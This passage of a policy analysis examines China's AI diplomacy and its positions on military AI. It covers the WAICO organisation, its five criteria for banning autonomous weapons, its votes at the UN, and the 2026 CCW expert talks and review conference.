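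UN Secretary-General António Guterres did not treat WAICO as a competitor. He attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Basu expects China to form a consensus among friendly states in WAICO and then use it to coordinate their positions at the UN, the reverse of the relationship the agreement implies.

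### Aid, exports and influence

More broadly, Basu argues that China's diplomacy and its technology exports support each other. Chinese firms such as Huawei already supply critical parts of the AI infrastructure in several Asian, African and Latin American countries, which gives Beijing leverage over how those countries use it. A Chinese language model might also censor discussion of the right to protest wherever it is used. Basu acknowledges that Chinese products are often cheaper and more efficient than Western ones, and that training programmes offer developing countries real opportunities.

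*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) makes a narrower argument about rules: if other governments adopt Beijing's approach and standards, Chinese companies will meet fewer barriers abroad and American ones will face higher costs. A Kenyan or Indonesian minister need not have the same concern about American market share.

The documents partly support the critics. The Action Plan lists "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry" as a form of capacity-building, alongside training and joint laboratories. Matching supply and demand is also the first function in WAICO's Article 3, and China is by far the largest supplier among the members. In September 2025 China added an AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, named after "AI Plus", its domestic programme for putting AI to work across the economy. None of this is hidden, and trade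 can help the buyer too, but it makes the aid hard to separate from the selling.

The two sides differ most over open source. China treats sharing models as proof of its generosity, and Xinhua reports in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) that users have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in the DigiChina forum, sees the same popularity as a chance to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. That risk seems smaller for models than for hardware. A ministry can keep running and retraining a model it has downloaded, whatever Beijing later decides, but it cannot keep running a data centre that needs Chinese parts and engineers if Beijing withholds them.

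Sun answered the critics by saying that the real danger is "individual countries and a small number of enterprises" monopolizing AI. Guterres made a similar point in Shanghai, saying that every nation needs a seat at the table. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and predicted that WAICO could become a leading institution. The signatures are better evidence of support than praise from guests at a Chinese conference, reported by Chinese state media. In May 2026 Basu could still write that developing countries had not backed Beijing's new institutions, but two months later more than two dozen of them did.

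Many other countries have not joined WAICO. The members as of August, listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, do not include India, Nigeria, Egypt or Mexico. Thailand is not on the list either, though its prime minister spoke at the conference's opening. Kapoor and Saad write that countries with little AI of their own may flock to China. They say India faces a dilemma because it is wary of technological dependency but has not yet built the sovereign capabilities that would spare it the choice.

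Much of what China can show for its commitments so far is documents. Sun said that China "always honors its commitments", and then named a resolution, a plan, an initiative and a new organization. Basu mentions some more tangible results: workshops, a centre for AI cooperation with the BRICS countries that opened in Shanghai in January 2025, and another with Laos. According to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), China's planning agency has published case studies of foreign cooperation for three years running, with ten in the latest collection. The agency chose the cases itself and will have picked good ones, so they show that projects exist but not how well the typical project works.

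Xi's new promises are easier to check. He said China would provide 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, set up application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries access to a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. The training comes to about a thousand places a year for the whole developing world, or a few per country.

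## What became of the commitments on military AI and human control of weapons?

In a speech in Xi'an in August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, who heads the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, called for human control of AI but did not mention weapons. In October, Sun told the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that "relevant weapons systems must remain under human control", according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

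China has made its demand about weapons in a separate series of documents, so leaving it out of the 2025 Action Plan did not mean dropping it. China followed the 2021 paper with the July 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons, the 2025 military submission, and a series of statements at summits and UN meetings.

### What China kept and cut by 2025

*Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), the military AI submission from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, offers five principles and three suggestions for what states should do next. The table compares it with the eight paragraphs the ministry published in December 2021.

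| 2021 paragraph | Kept | Sharpened | Softened | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic security | No "absolute military advantage"; avoid miscalculation | Do not undermine others' "legitimate security interests" | – | Warnings about escalation and strategic stability |
| Military policy | AI not a tool for hegemony | – | "Start a war" becomes "launching an invasion" | Opposition to using an AI advantage against other countries' sovereignty |
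| Law and ethics | Humanitarian law; fewer collateral casualties; "AI for good" | The law covers military uses of AI, not only new weapons; respect for human dignity and rights | – | Misuse of weapons and indiscriminate effects |
| Technological security | Weapons "must be under human control" | – | – | Human suspension; limits on military use of data |
| Research and development | Human as "final subject of responsibility"; training | – | – | Self-restraint in research; human-machine interaction across the life cycle; accountability mechanism |
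| Risk management | Tiered and categorized management | Testing according to risk level | Action on proliferation must not hinder innovation | No premature use |
| Rule-making | Multilateralism and broad consensus | Explicit support for the UN's role | "Governance frameworks" only, without a "universal international regime" | – |
| Cooperation | Peaceful uses of technology | – | Help from "developed countries" becomes cooperation among all | Ideological lines and overstretched national security |

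China kept its principles but dropped most of the practical measures. In 2021, one sentence required human control of weapons and set the goal that humans be able to suspend them. In 2025, China repeated only the requirement of human control. The clause on human-machine interaction, also dropped, had implied that people should be involved in a weapon's design, testing and use, not just in the order to launch it. Without these clauses, it is much less clear what human control would involve.

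The two documents are about the same length, so lack of space doesn't explain the cuts. The subject may explain some of them. China was answering a resolution on military AI in general, which includes software for logistics and intelligence, and an emergency stop matters less for a supply-planning program than for a drone. But China kept a sentence on weapons, and could have mentioned suspension there in a few words.

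The change in wording from starting a war to launching an invasion looks like a weaker commitment, since a country can start a war with missiles or a blockade without invading. But it could also be due to translation, as several apparent changes in the 2023 Initiative were.

The main addition is a "people-centered approach in military applications of AI". China groups human control, human responsibility, and respect for human dignity and human rights under this heading. The 2021 paper mentioned people's well-being but not their dignity or rights. China does not define the approach, and offers to discuss it with other states until they reach a consensus.

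### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

China came closest to proposing a definite rule in its July 2022 working paper. China (2022) suggested that states sort autonomous weapons into two classes, ban the unacceptable ones and regulate the acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five characteristics:

1. It carries a payload sufficient to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
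3. Once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what people expected.

China wrote that states could ban weapons with all five characteristics by following the example of the CCW protocol on blinding lasers. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. It must also comply with the basic principles of humanitarian law: distinction between military and civilian targets, proportionality between civilian harm and military gain, and precaution. China thus made human suspension a condition for acceptability in 2022, after calling for efforts towards it in 2021. The working paper also repeats the clause on human-machine interaction across the life cycle.

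Suppose an officer sends out a drone that looks for tanks along part of the front and chooses which ones to hit. The drone clearly meets the first criterion, because it carries an explosive charge. It probably fails the second, because the officer keeps some control throughout, and it certainly fails the third, because the officer can recall it. It also fails the fourth, because it attacks only objects that match its profile of a tank. It might hit a bus by mistake, but that is different from killing regardless of target. If its software is fixed, it fails the fifth. The drone therefore meets only one of the five criteria, and China's proposal would not ban it.

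If the enemy jams the radio link and the drone carries on, nobody can intervene or recall it, so it meets three of the criteria for an unacceptable weapon. That is not enough to make it unacceptable, but it is no longer acceptable either, because people cannot suspend it. China's scheme has no class for this weapon. Yet jamming is a main reason to want autonomy. The working paper itself describes the purpose of autonomy as reducing dependence on humans and outside resources and improving survival on the battlefield.

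Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, objects that cumulative criteria leave out a wide range of weapons that might still break humanitarian law, for example because they cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers. The ban would also probably add little to existing law, since humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which likely covers anything that meets the fourth criterion. An army is also unlikely to want a weapon that it cannot stop and that kills whoever is nearby, including its own troops. China described its list as "not limited to" the five characteristics, but if states added a sixth on the same cumulative basis, the ban would become even narrower.

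China replies that definition must come first. In the working paper, it called a definition the key to negotiating any practical control and argued that broad restrictions could weaken countries' legitimate defence and their peaceful use of the same technology. It added that autonomy in one step of an attack does not necessarily make the attack indiscriminate. According to Mako, China has since said that it supports a binding treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states agree on definitions and scope.

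This argument has some merit. States cannot enforce a ban on something they cannot describe, and under the consensus rule an unresolved dispute over the definition could block a treaty anyway. But the argument doesn't justify the cumulative test, because states could define autonomous weapons broadly and still ban only a few kinds, putting conditions on the rest.

### Votes and summits

China abstained when the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, and again in the First Committee on 6 November 2025, when 156 states voted in favour and the United States and Russia voted against. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign for a treaty, the 2025 resolution called on the CCW's members to finish the elements of a possible instrument "with a view to future negotiation". This was close to what China says it wants, but it raised the prospect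 of negotiation before everyone had agreed on a definition. Abstaining was consistent with China's stated position and also avoided a commitment.

China has moved away from endorsing the documents issued at the summits on responsible military AI, which are held outside the UN. In The Hague in February 2023, it joined the United States and about 60 other countries in a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, it declined to support a more detailed blueprint.

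At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed a declaration, but China and the United States did not, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The Chinese delegate, Li Chijiang, still told the meeting that weapon systems should always remain under human control.

The Foreign Ministry's readout, as Geopolitechs translates it, gives no reason for not signing the declaration. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, explained the decision by saying that phrases such as "responsible use" were too vague and that the declaration could lock in the lead of Western countries. The first complaint is odd, because China has asked for a "prudent and responsible" approach since 2021 without defining it. Jin also wrote that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop and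 deploy its own systems. That is the most persuasive of these reasons, but it is a journalist's explanation, not the government's.

### The nuclear statement

China did accept one specific commitment with the United States. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner, almost exactly the wording of the 2021 paper.

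The nuclear sentence is narrower than the 2021 paper's demand but much clearer, because it identifies both the weapon and the decision that a human must make. The 2021 paper does not mention nuclear weapons. The nuclear sentence does not cover AI in early warning or in the intelligence a leader would rely on, so software could shape the choice even if a human formally made it. The two leaders issued a political statement with no means of verification. Both sides probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine decide.

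### Chinese military work on autonomy

China's armed forces are building AI into their weapons and command systems, a policy they call "intelligentization". At A Coruña, the Chinese delegation said China would advance this policy in line with its security needs and with trends in other armies. It added that China would not engage in an arms race and would maintain "policy transparency". The armed forces displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and underwater craft at the military parade in Beijing in September 2025, but the display did not show how autonomously they can operate.

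Mako writes that China is developing many of the autonomous capabilities that its five criteria would leave legal, though he does not name particular systems. He also points out that China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires it to review whether each new weapon would be lawful. China reveals very little about these reviews, and Mako says the same of other major powers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Chinese engineers build in a way to suspend a weapon's operation, as the 2022 working paper requires.

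### What China argued in the 2026 expert talks

The CCW's expert group had until September 2026 to agree on elements of a possible instrument. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) lists 26 countries that spoke five times or more at the March session, and China is not one of them. The United States caused the main dispute over human control that month by rejecting the term and proposing "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

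On 31 August Brazil read out a statement for about 40 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. China did not join it. Its own speech that day, in the automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), concerned which weapons the text should cover. The draft described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operating it. Two further sentences drew the boundary:

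- A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has only set the range of potential targets, or their characteristics.
- It does not count if the people carrying out the attack have chosen the specific target or group of targets.

China called the first sentence vague and asked the group to delete it because it might cover missiles and other weapons that involve human intervention. But that sentence makes clear that the drone that hunts for tanks is an autonomous weapon, since the officer told it to look for tanks and left the choice of tank to the machine. Without the sentence, China or any other state could argue that the officer had already chosen the targets. Pakistan's delegate called it "the heart of the paragraph" and warned that a narrow description could leave the weapons of most concern outside any rules. China's worry about missiles was legitimate, but the second sentence already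 excluded a missile that a person aims at a specific target.

China also wanted the text to say that these weapons are designed to kill people and capable of doing so. Russia, the United States and India also wanted the description to mention lethality. Switzerland objected to defining the weapons by what they are designed to do, because that would shift attention from what a weapon can do to what its maker says it is for. A manufacturer could say that a drone is designed to destroy tanks and that the deaths of the tank crews are incidental.

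China got neither change. On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, the chair stated for the record that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted tests of design purpose. The chair added that a weapon that chooses its own targets within a class is still covered, according to the United Nations transcript. China could have blocked the report under the consensus rule but accepted it. This is evidence of some flexibility, although the elements are not binding.

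### The late deletions

The report lost several safeguards on its last day. American and Russian diplomats pushed for the deletions in a closed meeting, with about ten lawyers on each side, according to a Washington Post investigation relayed by Tan (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The deleted text required systems to work predictably and reliably, users of AI weapons to consider ethics, and a human to review AI-identified targets before a strike. Tan writes for Xinhua, which has an obvious interest in passing on a story that embarrasses Washington, but this one also embarrasses Russia, and the Post based it on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks.

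Tan does not mention China's part in that meeting, but China joined a consensus on a text that omitted some of its own earlier requests. In the 2021 paper, it had called for reliable AI. In its November 2022 paper on AI ethics, it had asked governments to prioritize ethics and to require developers to make AI predictable. China had never asked for human review of each target.

### The November review conference

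At a September committee meeting to prepare the CCW's seventh review conference, China said it favoured new rules for emerging technologies, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. China did not, however, ask for treaty negotiations to begin. According to the United Nations transcript of a later session, it hoped the conference would agree by consensus on a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage. Austria told the same session that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining disputes, and that the agreed elements should now become the basis for negotiating a protocol.

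The conference, which ran from 16 to 20 November 2026, ended with an agreement to hold more talks. Opposition from large arms producers "like the US and Russia" weakened the deal, which left open whether future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The article does not show that China opposed a stronger outcome. But China can easily accept this one, because the talks continue in the forum it prefers and it has not had to decide whether conditions are ripe for a treaty.
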